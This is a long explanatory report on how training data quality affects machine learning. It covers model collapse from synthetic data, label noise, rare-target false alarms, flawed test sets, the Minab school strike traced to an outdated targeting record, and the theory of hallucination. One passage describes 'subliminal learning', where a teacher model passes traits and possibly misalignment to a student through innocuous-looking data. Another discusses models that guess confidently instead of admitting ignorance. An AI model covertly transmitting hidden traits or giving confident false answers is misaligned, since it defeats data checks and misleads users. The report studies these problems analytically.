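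Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any increase in average error, unlimited growth in that error, and the disappearance of rare data. In one experiment with generated faces, a measure of error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser's group disagreed because it had stopped rising.

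Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic growth in average error is unlikely while real data accumulate, but they expect models to lose an unknown amount of rare data. Some of them worked on Gerstgrasser's paper, so they are partly defending their own result. They calculate that the time until a simple model produces only one outcome is proportional to the size of the dataset, so at the scale of the web, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing that this had begun.

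That calculation offers little reassurance about rare cases. The chance that a round of generation produces no images of the missile launcher depends on the expected number of such images, and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. If the expected number is one, a billion generated images have the same 37% chance of containing no launcher as a thousand do.

### Tests on medical data

In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on 216,307 chest X-ray reports, then trained four more generations, each only on reports generated by the previous one. The vocabulary fell from about 12,000 words to about 200. By the fourth generation, a sample of reports mentioned no masses, nodules or fractures, while the most common diagnoses, such as pneumonia, remained. Every generation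 started from the same base model, so the damage had to come from the data.

In another experiment, a model that writes reports from X-ray images received real images throughout, but from the second generation on it learned from synthetic reports. The share of reports that stated "no acute findings" despite a serious abnormality rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Real images didn't prevent this because the reports serve as labels, and the labels had become wrong.

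The preprint's figures for individual conditions need caution. Detection of collapsed lungs fell from 82% to 30% according to one passage, but according to another, the final model reported the condition in 95% of images while classifying 95% of images as normal. The software that counted diagnoses may have treated "no collapsed lung" as a positive finding.

Hospitals keep their old records when they train a model, so the experiments that mixed in real data are more realistic. In a smaller test with 5,000 reports per generation, perplexity on real reports started at about 5.4. After four generations it was 211.5 without real data, 8.2 with 25% real data and 6.2 with 75%. Using 25% real data therefore prevented most of the loss on this measure. But the vocabulary with 25% real data was only 43 words, compared with 62 without any. Selecting the synthetic reports closest to real ones, and favouring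 unusual real reports, raised it to 93. This is still tiny, so a model can have good perplexity despite an extreme loss of variety.

He and colleagues also found that perplexity rose even higher, to 346.6 instead of 211.5, when they generated five times as many reports by the last generation. The 211.5 figure had a standard deviation of 209, so the difference could be due to chance. The extra reports preserved slightly more vocabulary, 84 words instead of 62, but almost all of it was still lost.

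Two doctors edited 100 generated hospital discharge summaries from a similar experiment until they were clinically acceptable. They changed 57% of the text from the first generation of the model, which had trained on real summaries, and about 88% of the text from the third and fourth. The generator was therefore poor even before the loop began, and a better one might decline more slowly. *Clinical Model Autophagy*, a viewpoint article, describes the same loop in hospital records as a theoretical risk.

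Using several generators may not help much. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) compared synthetic text from one source with text from several in more than 1,000 GPT-2 training runs. The share of synthetic data mattered much more than the number of sources. With entirely synthetic data, using several sources reduced perplexity by about two points, a result only just below the usual threshold for statistical significance. With half synthetic data, there was no benefit.

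### Why a fixed simulator does not collapse

If a batch of 1,000 images from a physics simulator such as Salsa happens to contain no launchers, the program can still produce launchers in the next batch, and the user can request 100. Earlier output doesn't affect later output, so sampling errors can't compound. Other errors remain but don't grow. A launcher model with the wrong shape produces the same wrong radar echo in every batch until someone corrects the file.

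This protection disappears if developers refit the simulator to its own output. They might, for example, estimate how rough the ground is from a collection that contains simulated images, then use that estimate to generate more images. *Who's afraid of synthetic data?*, a paper on simulated patients in medicine, applies the warning about collapse both to programs that choose simulation parameters at random and to generators of tissue images. It recommends keeping a permanent set of real examples out of training, limiting the ratio of synthetic to real data, and using synthetic data to supplement real data rather than replace them.

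If a team fine-tunes the image generator FLUX on a few real photographs of a tank, then trains a detector on the images it generates, errors don't compound because FLUX isn't trained on its own output. They could start to compound if the team fine-tuned the next version of FLUX on those images.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Generated data can also carry information that a reader wouldn't notice. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" language model a preference for owls and had it generate number sequences. A "student" model trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls. Misalignment (a tendency towards harmful behaviour) could spread the same way, so checking generated examples for harmful content may not be enough to prevent this.

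The effect held when teacher and student shared the same underlying model. Nature Asia's summary of the version published in 2026 gives the example of a teacher and student both based on GPT-4.1. It adds that the mechanism is unclear and that the traits were simple, such as favourite animals and trees.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. If so, the risk depends on how developers train the student as well as on which model they use. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check this explanation for GPT-4.1.

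## How wrong and outdated labels become wrong predictions

In the chest X-ray experiment, real images didn't protect the model because the reports used as labels had become wrong. Labels written by people are often wrong too. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026), citing earlier studies, puts the share of incorrect labels in real-world datasets at roughly 5%. The harm from these errors depends mostly on which labels are wrong. A model can often recover from random errors, but it learns systematic errors as if they were correct.

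### Errors scattered at random

Neural networks can memorise random labels, so a perfect score on the training data is no evidence that the labels are right. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by replacing every label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. A network called Inception still learned the assigned label for every training image, but it scored 9.8% on new images, no better than guessing. A network also memorised 95% of about a million random labels on ImageNet, a far larger collection with 1,000 classes.

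A year later, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) reported a seemingly opposite result in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and added 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. The best network still recognised 91% of new digits.

The two results are compatible because Rolnick and colleagues left a small signal in the labels. For each correct label there are 100 random ones, of which about ten are right by chance, so about 11 labels in 101 are correct. Among images of a seven, the label "7" appears about 10.9% of the time and each of the other nine digits about 9.9%. The correct labels all push the model's weights in the same direction, while the effects of the wrong labels largely cancel out because they are spread across nine digits.

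This averaging requires a lot of data. With ten random labels for every correct one, the network needed about 2,000 correctly labelled digits to reach 90% accuracy. With 50, it needed about 10,000, which brought the total to 510,000 training images. Rolnick and colleagues added wrong labels without removing any correct ones, whereas an analyst who mislabels a tank usually loses one of the few tank images available. The researchers found that losing correct examples did more damage than adding wrong ones. A developer with a dozen images of a missile launcher therefore can't count on errors averaging out.

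Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved how far the tolerance goes when data are unlimited. Suppose there are K classes, and a share α of labels changes to one of the other classes, each equally likely. If pₖ is the true probability that an image belongs to class k, the probability that it carries the label k is

qₖ = (1 − α − α/(K − 1)) · pₖ + α/(K − 1)

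As long as α is below (K − 1)/K, the number multiplying pₖ is positive, so the class with the largest pₖ also has the largest qₖ. With ten classes, the best answer stays the same until 90% of the labels are wrong. For example, if a blurred image has a 70% chance of showing a T-72 tank and a 30% chance of showing a T-62, then with 20% label noise the two labels have probabilities of 57% and 26%, and a model that learns these values still answers "T-72".

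But the model's confidence has fallen from 70% to 57%. In Rolnick's most extreme experiment, a network that matched the label frequencies would give the right digit a probability of only about 11%. Random label errors can therefore make a model poorly calibrated even when they leave its answers unchanged.

More recent work supports this tolerance, within limits. In *Why Can Accurate Models Be Learned from Inaccurate Annotations?*, Si, Cui and colleagues (2025) corrupted the lists that mark which of CIFAR-100's 100 classes apply to each photograph. Accuracy hardly changed when each entry had up to a 10% chance of being flipped. At 10%, if the entries flip independently, a photograph has about ten wrong labels on average, and one photograph in ten loses its correct label. The main patterns in the network's final layer stayed almost the same, and the noise mainly affected the minor ones. But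 the training method was designed to choose among several candidate labels, so the result doesn't carry over directly to datasets with one label per image.

In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 small networks on the same random CIFAR-10 labels, each from a different random starting point, to see how networks that have memorised noise handle new images. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On new images, they became more confident as training went on, but also disagreed more with one another. Developers can treat confident disagreement between separately trained networks as a warning sign that the networks have memorised noise.

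Random labels also took longer to learn. According to a curve that Attri and Guth fitted to their results, a network with a very large training set would need about ten passes through the data to learn 95% of the true labels, and about 35 to learn the same share of random ones. This fits earlier findings described by Priebe and colleagues, in which correctly labelled examples dominated early training. Developers can therefore limit the damage from random errors by stopping training early. This probably does little against errors that follow a simple pattern, since a network can learn those as quickly as correct labels.

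### Errors that follow a pattern

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes annotation errors as structured and predictable, and criticises correction methods for assuming that errors are random or depend only on the class. For example, some labels in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, are wrong because the radiology reports were ambiguously worded. If many reports contain the same ambiguous phrase, the same error is repeated throughout the model's training data.

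The simplest pattern is an error that affects one class more than another. Suppose analysts label 20% of tanks as lorries but never label a lorry as a tank. An image with a true probability p of showing a tank carries the label "tank" with probability 0.8p. A model that learns from these labels answers "tank" only if 0.8p is above 50%, which means p must be above 62.5%. It gets clear images right and wrongly answers "lorry" for images where p is between 50% and 62.5%. Priebe and colleagues quote a formula for two classes with error rates α and β, which gives the resulting increase in the error rate as a factor of

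1 + 2|α − β| / (1 − 2 · max(α, β))

Here the factor is about 1.67. This is the worst case, in which every image is close to the 62.5% threshold. If both error rates were 20%, the factor would be 1 and the best decision wouldn't change, although more labels would be wrong.

Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) showed in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* that classifiers with ten classes can tolerate random label errors up to a rate of 90%, but the limit for class-dependent errors can fall to 50% when all the errors in one class go to the same wrong class. Real networks can lose accuracy at lower error rates because they learn from limited data. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025), citing Oyen's work, reports a loss of up to about 20% of test accuracy when 20% of labels are wrong in this way.

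Labelling errors do most harm when they depend on what an image shows. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 images of tanks show them under camouflage nets, and analysts mislabel 27 of those 30 as lorries. Only 2.7% of all the labels are wrong, but 90% of the labels for netted tanks are. The model learns to classify netted tanks as lorries, and more images labelled by the same analysts would only reinforce this error. If the 27 errors were spread across all 1,000 images, they would do less harm, because most images similar to each mislabelled one would have the correct label.

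Oyen and colleagues tested such errors on artificial data, using points on a plane instead of photographs. Their small network tolerated random errors well. But when they concentrated the errors where they could create a false boundary between classes, accuracy dropped significantly with only 10% or 20% of the labels wrong. Methods designed to correct for label noise also lost accuracy. To choose the most damaging pattern, Oyen and colleagues used the true probabilities, which a careless analyst wouldn't know, so real errors are probably less harmful.

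Outdated labels tend to belong to this group. When an army sells the trucks at a depot to a haulage firm, the labels on all images of those trucks become wrong at once, and the images share a background, a paint scheme and probably a viewing angle. A model can easily learn from them that civilian trucks of that kind are military. Training several networks and comparing their answers won't reveal the error, because they will all have learned it.

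### When real targets are rare

Even a low rate of random errors can leave a rare class with more false labels than true ones. Suppose 10,000 training images include 10 real targets, and a random 1% of the labels are wrong. On average, about 100 of the other 9,990 images will be labelled as targets, while nearly all the real targets will keep their label. About 91% of the images labelled as targets will therefore contain no target. Labellers would have to make fewer than one mistake per 1,000 images to keep false target labels from outnumbering true ones.

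Ten real targets are too few for a model to learn what a target looks like, although in theory it could do so with enough examples, because each clear image of a target or non-target has a 99% chance of being labelled correctly. Developers often give a rare class extra weight so that the model learns to predict it, but here that makes the problem worse. If they weight the 110 "targets" to count as much in total as the other 9,890 images, each "target" counts about 90 times. The 100 false ones then weigh almost as much as all the correctly labelled non-targets. A model that can't distinguish these false targets from other non-targets will give an ordinary non-target about a 48% chance of being a target, so a slight resemblance to a real target could trigger an alarm.

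The rarity of targets also affects how a model performs in use, even if every training label was correct. Suppose 10,000 objects pass a sensor, 10 of them are targets, and the model detects 95% of targets. The following table shows the results at two false-alarm rates (the share of non-targets that the model marks as targets).

| | 1% false-alarm rate | 2% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets detected | 9.5 | 9.5 |
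| False alarms | 99.9 | 199.8 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | about 9% | about 4.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 99.0% | 98.0% |

A rise of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate halves the share of alarms that are correct, but barely changes overall accuracy. Pattern errors in the training labels can easily cause such a rise. For example, if labellers have marked a common type of lorry as a target, and it makes up 1% of the traffic, the model's false-alarm rate rises by about one percentage point.

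A second model helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the same detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, it would confirm about nine of the real targets and only one of the 100 false alarms, so 90% of the confirmed alarms would be correct. But if both models learned from the same mislabelled lorries, the second would confirm most of the first one's false alarms. An analyst who saw them agree could then become more confident in a wrong answer.

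A missed target and a false alarm also differ in the harm they cause. According to *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, most methods for handling label noise try to raise overall accuracy and ignore cases where one type of error matters more. The Neyman-Pearson approach sets a limit on the most serious error, such as a missed tumour, and then reduces the other errors as far as that limit allows. A developer who ignores wrong labels may believe the model is within the limit when it isn't.

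### Test sets that contain the same errors

A test can only reveal a learned error if the test labels are right. Suppose the same analysts labelled the training and test images and made the same systematic error in both, including in 3% of the test labels. A model that copies the error scores 100%, while a model that is always correct scores 97%. A developer who trusts the test will choose the worse model. Random test errors don't have this effect, because no model can predict them and they lower every good model's score by about the same amount.

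Some of the most widely used test sets contain enough wrong labels to matter. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten collections of images, text and sound. An algorithm picked out suspicious labels, and five paid online workers then checked each one, or a sample of them in the two largest collections. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. The paper estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of doodles.

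For ImageNet the figure was almost 6%, but the estimate rose to nearly 20% when experts also checked labels that the algorithm hadn't flagged. About half of those errors are pictures that show both the labelled object and another object from ImageNet's list of categories, so roughly 9% of the labels are plainly wrong. That is still a lot for a dataset on which researchers have compared models by fractions of a percentage point.

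When Northcutt and colleagues corrected labels in ImageNet, the overall ranking of 34 models hardly changed, but it almost reversed on the 1,428 images for which a majority of workers had agreed on a different label. On those images, NASNet-large matched the original wrong labels most often, at 19.6%, but came 29th on the corrected ones. The much smaller ResNet-18 came last on the wrong labels, at 6.5%, and first on the corrected ones, at 82.4%. The larger network had apparently learned more of the labellers' habits. If these images made up 9% of the test instead of 2.9%, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on correct labels, but ResNet-50 would still score higher on the original ones.

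The comparison may favour models that resemble ResNet-50, because a ResNet-50 picked out the suspicious ImageNet labels and suggested the replacements. A similar reversal on CIFAR-10 rests on only 18 images. Northcutt and colleagues couldn't tell whether the larger models had learned the errors during training or their designers had tuned them to the flawed test. The models are old now, so the exact rankings matter less than the fact that a standard test couldn't show the problem.

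### Faults that appear late

Errors that tests miss may stay hidden until the model is in use. In *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google (2021) called this a data cascade, a chain of harmful effects that starts with a data problem and becomes apparent much later. They interviewed 53 people who were building AI for areas such as health and agriculture in India, the United States, and East and West Africa, and 92% had experienced at least one cascade. The group was small and the figure isn't a failure rate for AI projects, but it suggests that the problem is common where data are hard to collect.

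The delay makes a fault harder to fix. If a team finds after the first 100 images that its labelling guide counts inflatable decoys as tanks, it can relabel them in an hour. If it finds out a year later, it may have to relabel the whole collection, retrain every model built on it, and repeat the tests those models passed. The people who wrote the guide may have left by then. Sambasivan and colleagues thought many cascades were avoidable and blamed incentives that reward work on models more than work on data.

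### Searching for wrong labels

Northcutt and colleagues found suspicious labels with a method called confident learning, which compares each label with a model's prediction. The software first splits the data into parts and trains models so that each image gets its prediction from a model that hasn't seen it. It then calculates a threshold for each class j, which is the average probability of class j among the images labelled j:

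tⱼ = average of p(j | x) over all images x labelled j

An image labelled i counts as a probable j if the model's probability that it belongs to class j is at least tⱼ. If the image reaches the threshold for several classes, it counts as the most probable of them. Suppose the average probability of "T-72" among images labelled "T-72" is 80%, which makes 80% the threshold for that class. An image labelled "T-62" then counts as a probable error if the model gives it an 85% chance of being a T-72, but not if the model gives it a 70% chance.

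The software uses these counts to estimate how many images with each label really belong to another class, and therefore how many labels are wrong in total. If it estimates 200 errors, it selects the 200 images whose given label is least probable relative to the most probable alternative, and people check them.

The method saves a lot of work but makes many mistakes. On average, people confirmed errors in only 51% of the labels it flagged. It tends to flag correct labels on unusual pictures, such as a view of a runway from inside a cockpit labelled "airliner". In a dataset of military vehicles, it might well flag the rare views that the developer most needs to keep, so deleting flagged images without checking them is risky. It also misses errors. In the expert review of ImageNet, 41% of the flagged labels had some fault, but so did 16% of the unflagged labels, which were far more numerous.

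Confident learning is weakest against errors that depend on what an image shows, because it assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. If analysts have labelled every inflatable decoy as a tank, a model trained on some of the decoys will confidently classify the rest as tanks too. The predictions then match the labels, so the software doesn't flag the decoys. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) similarly suggests that random human slips are probably easy to fix and that errors on images people find difficult are harder. Northcutt and Athalye are affiliated with Cleanlab, a company that sells software based on confident learning, so they have an interest in the method.

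Human checkers also make mistakes. Workers changed one ImageNet label from "tick" to "scorpion", but the animal was a camel spider, which is neither. They spent about five seconds on each image, while the experts spent 67 seconds. At the experts' pace, checking the 110 "targets" in the earlier example would take about two hours, and checking all 10,000 images would take 186 hours. A team with a rare class should probably start with the "targets", because checking them would remove nearly all the false ones, though it wouldn't find a real target that somebody had labelled as background.

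Choosing which images to label can also concentrate errors. In active learning, a model is used to select the images likely to improve it most, often those where its predictions are least certain, and people label them. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) reports that when people mislabel these images, the result can be worse than labelling images without this selection. It proposes spending part of the budget on labelling some images a second time, which produced cleaner data for the same money. A second label from a different person would presumably help more than one from the same analyst, who may repeat the mistake.

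### The outdated record behind the Minab school strike

The strike of February 28, 2026 on the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran, involved an outdated database record rather than a wrong training label. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Egypt Independent.

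NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises Bloomberg's investigation of the strike, which drew on interviews with more than two dozen current and former US officials. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. But the main US targeting database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility.

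NDTV also cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that didn't show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, since seven-year-old images would date from about 2019. The officials may have had less detailed images, or the stated age may be approximate.

The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 used a tool that wasn't linked to the targeting database. This kind of weakness was known. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. An automated replacement is years behind schedule, and a US government watchdog criticised long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

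US Central Command used AI in the operation through the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps planners choose targets. The Decoder reports that the system included Anthropic's Claude model and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Bloomberg's sources blamed the school strike on over-reliance on such tools, a rushed schedule and cuts to the teams that protect civilians. But The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. The head of Central Command has said that humans kept the final authority.

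Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175*, which also relays Bloomberg's report, says Palantir denies responsibility for the original data and the gaps in intelligence, and maintains that there is no evidence its software caused the error. Palantir could be right even if Bloomberg's sources are too, because software can work as designed and still pass on a wrong record. After the strike, Palantir developed tools that recheck intelligence for gaps and contradictions that human reviewers have missed.

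Three sources told CNN that users had ignored the targeting system's warnings about outdated records for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The US military also has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder says it remains unclear whether anyone used it for this strike.

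There is still no official explanation. In March, a preliminary US inquiry found the United States responsible, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) and other outlets. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported that investigators didn't yet fully understand how the outdated data had reached Central Command. Egypt Independent reports that Central Command received the findings of an independent investigation in April, and quotes an official who said the later delay was due to the need for further examination. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that there was still no final accounting. The Pentagon had not published its review by late September, though anyone can check the commercial satellite images.

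Some targeting experts have suggested catching outdated entries by automatically comparing target lists with public sources such as Google Maps and having people review any mismatches. Most of the warnings would probably be false, for the same reason that most alarms about rare targets are false. If one entry in 1,000 were wrong and the comparison flagged it along with 1% of the correct ones, planners would have about 11 sites to check for every 1,000 targets, which is little work compared with the harm from one wrong entry.

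## How missing and false data lead to hallucination

A language model can make false statements even if every sentence in its training data is true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Three popular chatbots also each gave a different wrong title for his doctoral dissertation. Researchers use the term hallucination for output that is plausible but false or unsupported by the input.

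A model may hallucinate by guessing at a fact that its training data barely contain, or by repeating a falsehood in the data. More data on the subject, or training the model to say "I don't know", can help when facts are missing. Neither helps much when the data repeat a falsehood, because the model will usually state it with confidence.

Some errors come from the model rather than its training data. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", answering "two" or "three" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step, correctly counted one. The two models probably had similar training data, so Kalai and colleagues attribute the error to the weaker model, which receives text in chunks such as "EEP" instead of single letters.

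### Facts that appear only once

The theory of missing facts starts with an older statistical problem, which is to estimate how likely the next example is to be something new after n examples. Alan Turing's solution, which I. J. Good published in 1953, was to divide the number of examples that had appeared exactly once by n. This estimates the missing mass, the total probability of everything that hasn't yet appeared.

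Suppose a collection contains 1,000 statements, each giving one person's birthday, and 300 of them are about people who appear only once. A statement picked at random from the collection has a 30% chance of being about someone the other 999 don't mention, because that happens only when the person appears once. The chance that the next statement is about someone new is therefore about 30%.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) connected this estimate to language models. Developers first train a model to predict a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining, and the result is a base model. A well-calibrated base model should give facts missing from its training data about as much probability as they have in ordinary text, which is 30% in this example. But it can't tell the real birthday of a person missing from the data from the 364 wrong dates, so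 nearly all of that 30% goes to false statements, and the model will get about 30% of birthdays wrong.

The singleton rate is the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once, here 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. The model could memorise all 300 of those birthdays, but they matter because they indicate how often people missing from the data come up. The 30% is also an average over questions that ask about each person as often as the training text mentions them. It includes easy questions, such as Einstein's birthday, so someone who asks only about obscure people would get far more wrong answers.

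This result holds even though Kalai and Vempala assume that every training statement is true. Real data contain mistakes, which would probably lead to more errors. Kalai and Vempala also assume that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that no rule connects them. What a stranger had for lunch is arbitrary in this sense, whereas a model can learn a rule for comparing two numbers it has never seen together. Titles of published articles are arbitrary too, but most appear in several places, so the theorem doesn't imply that a model must invent them. Models have invented titles anyway, perhaps because they can't store every real one.

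Many facts that matter to an intelligence analyst are arbitrary and rare, such as the cargo of a particular ship on a particular voyage. More text on familiar subjects won't help a model learn them. If a developer adds 9,000 statements about people who already appear many times, the singleton rate falls from 30% to 3%, but the model learns nothing about anyone who was missing. Asking another model to rephrase the 300 rare statements would also lower the measured rate without adding a fact, and it would break the theorem's assumption that the statements are independent.

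Repetition can still reduce errors for a different reason. In 2025, Miao and Kearns tested the theory on small models and found that the models hallucinated more when more facts appeared only once in the training data. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples then reduced hallucination by up to 40%. The repetition worsened the models' calibration by making them overconfident about what they had seen, and so less likely to produce anything else.

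### Why generating is harder than checking

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument in 2025 to models that answer questions. They compared a model's statements with its performance on a simpler task, which is to decide whether a given statement is valid. Half the statements in this task are true ones from the training distribution, and half are errors chosen at random. The model accepts a statement as valid if it gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Let m be the share of statements it misjudges, V the number of valid statements, and r the share of false statements when it generates text itself. Then

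r ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the probability the model gives to all the statements it accepts and how often such statements really occur.

The proof treats the two kinds of mistake separately. A false statement that the model accepts has a probability above 1/E but makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the generated errors as to the misjudged share. When the model rejects true statements, calibration requires it to give all rejected statements together about as much probability as the true ones among them have in ordinary text. The rejected true statements can take up at most V/E of this probability, because each has at most 1/E, so the rest must go to false statements.

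In the birthday example, a base model would reject the true birthdays of people missing from its training data. These birthdays make up 30% of the true half of the test, or 15% of the whole test, so the formula gives an error rate of about 2 × 15% = 30%.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gives the accepted statements too much total probability, reducing it slightly will improve the model's predictions, and pretraining adjusts the model to make such improvements. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 fit this account. The model's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining, but less well after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers.

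### How much the theorem guarantees

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%,

r ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training statements and E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, E is 364. The table applies this to a perfectly calibrated model and a singleton rate of 30%.

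| Training statements | Facts that appear once | Correction for sample size | Guaranteed minimum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 242 points | none |
| 1 million | 300,000 | 11.8 points | 17.7% |
| 1 billion | 300 million | 0.5 points | 28.9% |

With 1,000 statements, the correction is larger than the singleton rate, so 30% is only an estimate. With a billion, the guaranteed minimum error is almost 30%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can come close to this minimum. With a billion statements, its error would be just under 30%.

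The 2024 theorem is weaker for questions with few possible answers. It subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. A birthday has one true date and 364 false ones, so the theorem subtracts 300/364, or 82 percentage points. It therefore guarantees nothing about birthdays, however large the dataset. It works better for facts such as who ate what, where and when, because the false combinations vastly outnumber the true ones.

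### Saying "I don't know"

These limits apply to calibrated base models, and a developer can avoid them. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers questions using a calculator and a database of answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates if the database is correct, but it is not a good model of ordinary text.

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it useful and accurate, a stage called post-training. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists after this stage partly because most tests reward guessing. They looked at ten popular tests, nine of which mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model is asked for 100 people's birthdays and knows 70 of them. If it guesses the other 30 instead of admitting that it doesn't know, its average score rises from 70 to about 70.1, but it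 makes about 30 false statements.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model is right with probability p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, each mistake costs nine points, and the model that guessed 30 birthdays would score about −199 instead of 70.

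The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. In 2025, OpenAI compared two of its small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost everything and was right on 24% of the questions and wrong on 75%. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% and was right on 22% and wrong on 26%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

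When the newer model did answer, it was still right only 46% of the time, so abstaining had reduced its wrong answers but not eliminated them. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis published a larger test of 6,000 questions that also penalises wrong answers. Only three of the models it tested gave more right answers than wrong ones. Both comparisons used questions chosen to be difficult. They also predate the leading models of 2026, so they are poor estimates of current error rates.

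Kalai and colleagues base their explanation on theory and a survey of tests. They didn't train models under different scoring rules to see whether hallucination fell. Three of the four work at OpenAI, which has an interest in blaming the tests that everyone uses. But their practical advice doesn't depend on whether the tests are to blame. An intelligence service can decide for itself that a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one, and score models accordingly.

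### Looking answers up

A developer can also have the model consult a database or a set of documents, a method called grounding. Kalai and Vempala note that this can help even if the database contains nothing beyond the training data, because the model no longer has to store every fact in its weights. Grounding can help more if the documents contain facts missing from the training data.

Grounding also makes errors easier to catch. A person or a program can compare a model's summary with the source document and remove unsupported claims. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no clear statistical reason why such errors must occur. OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 also showed a larger reduction in these errors than in errors about general knowledge. But models have added facts that weren't in a document even when users told them to use only that document, so somebody still has to check the summary.

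The documents a model consults have to be correct and up to date. A model that faithfully consulted the targeting database before the strike on Minab would have reported that the school was a military facility.

### Proofs that the error rate can become negligible

Some researchers have argued that hallucination can never be eliminated. In 2024, Xu and colleagues proved that, for some possible sets of correct answers, every language model that a computer can run will get infinitely many questions wrong. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept this in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, but show that it has little practical importance, because infinitely many questions can still have a tiny total probability of being asked. For example, infinitely many possible questions are longer than a million letters, but hardly anyone will ask one.

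Suzuki and colleagues prove that the probability of hallucination can come arbitrarily close to zero if the training data are good and plentiful enough, the algorithm is suitable, and the developer knows something about how long the questions tend to be. Their proof assumes nothing about how one answer relates to another, so the data presumably have to cover nearly every question users are likely to ask, and a developer with few examples can't provide that coverage.

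Their result is consistent with the singleton bound. If the data contain nearly every relevant fact many times, the singleton rate and the guaranteed error are both close to zero. Suzuki and colleagues set Kalai and Vempala's result aside because they take it to be about training data that differ from the real world. This seems to be a misreading. Kalai and Vempala draw the training data from the same distribution the model is supposed to reproduce, and facts are missing only because the sample is limited.

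Researchers have also studied, more abstractly, whether an algorithm can learn to produce correct strings from examples alone. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that for some collections of formal languages, an algorithm can succeed only if it is allowed to keep making errors forever, although their share can fall to zero. For other collections, the share can't fall below a fixed level. These theorems don't concern gaps in training data and give no error rate for any real model. The paper also shows that an algorithm can keep its error rate low by repeating a few correct strings, even when most of its distinct outputs are wrong. A chatbot that is usually asked about the same few vehicles could look reliable for the same reason.

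### Falsehoods in the training data

A base model learns to reproduce its training text, including the mistakes. If 20% of the statements about a subject contain the same mistake, a model that matches these frequencies will make it about 20% of the time. If a developer has the model always give its most probable answer, the model will avoid the mistake when a minority of the statements contain it, but will make it every time when a majority do.

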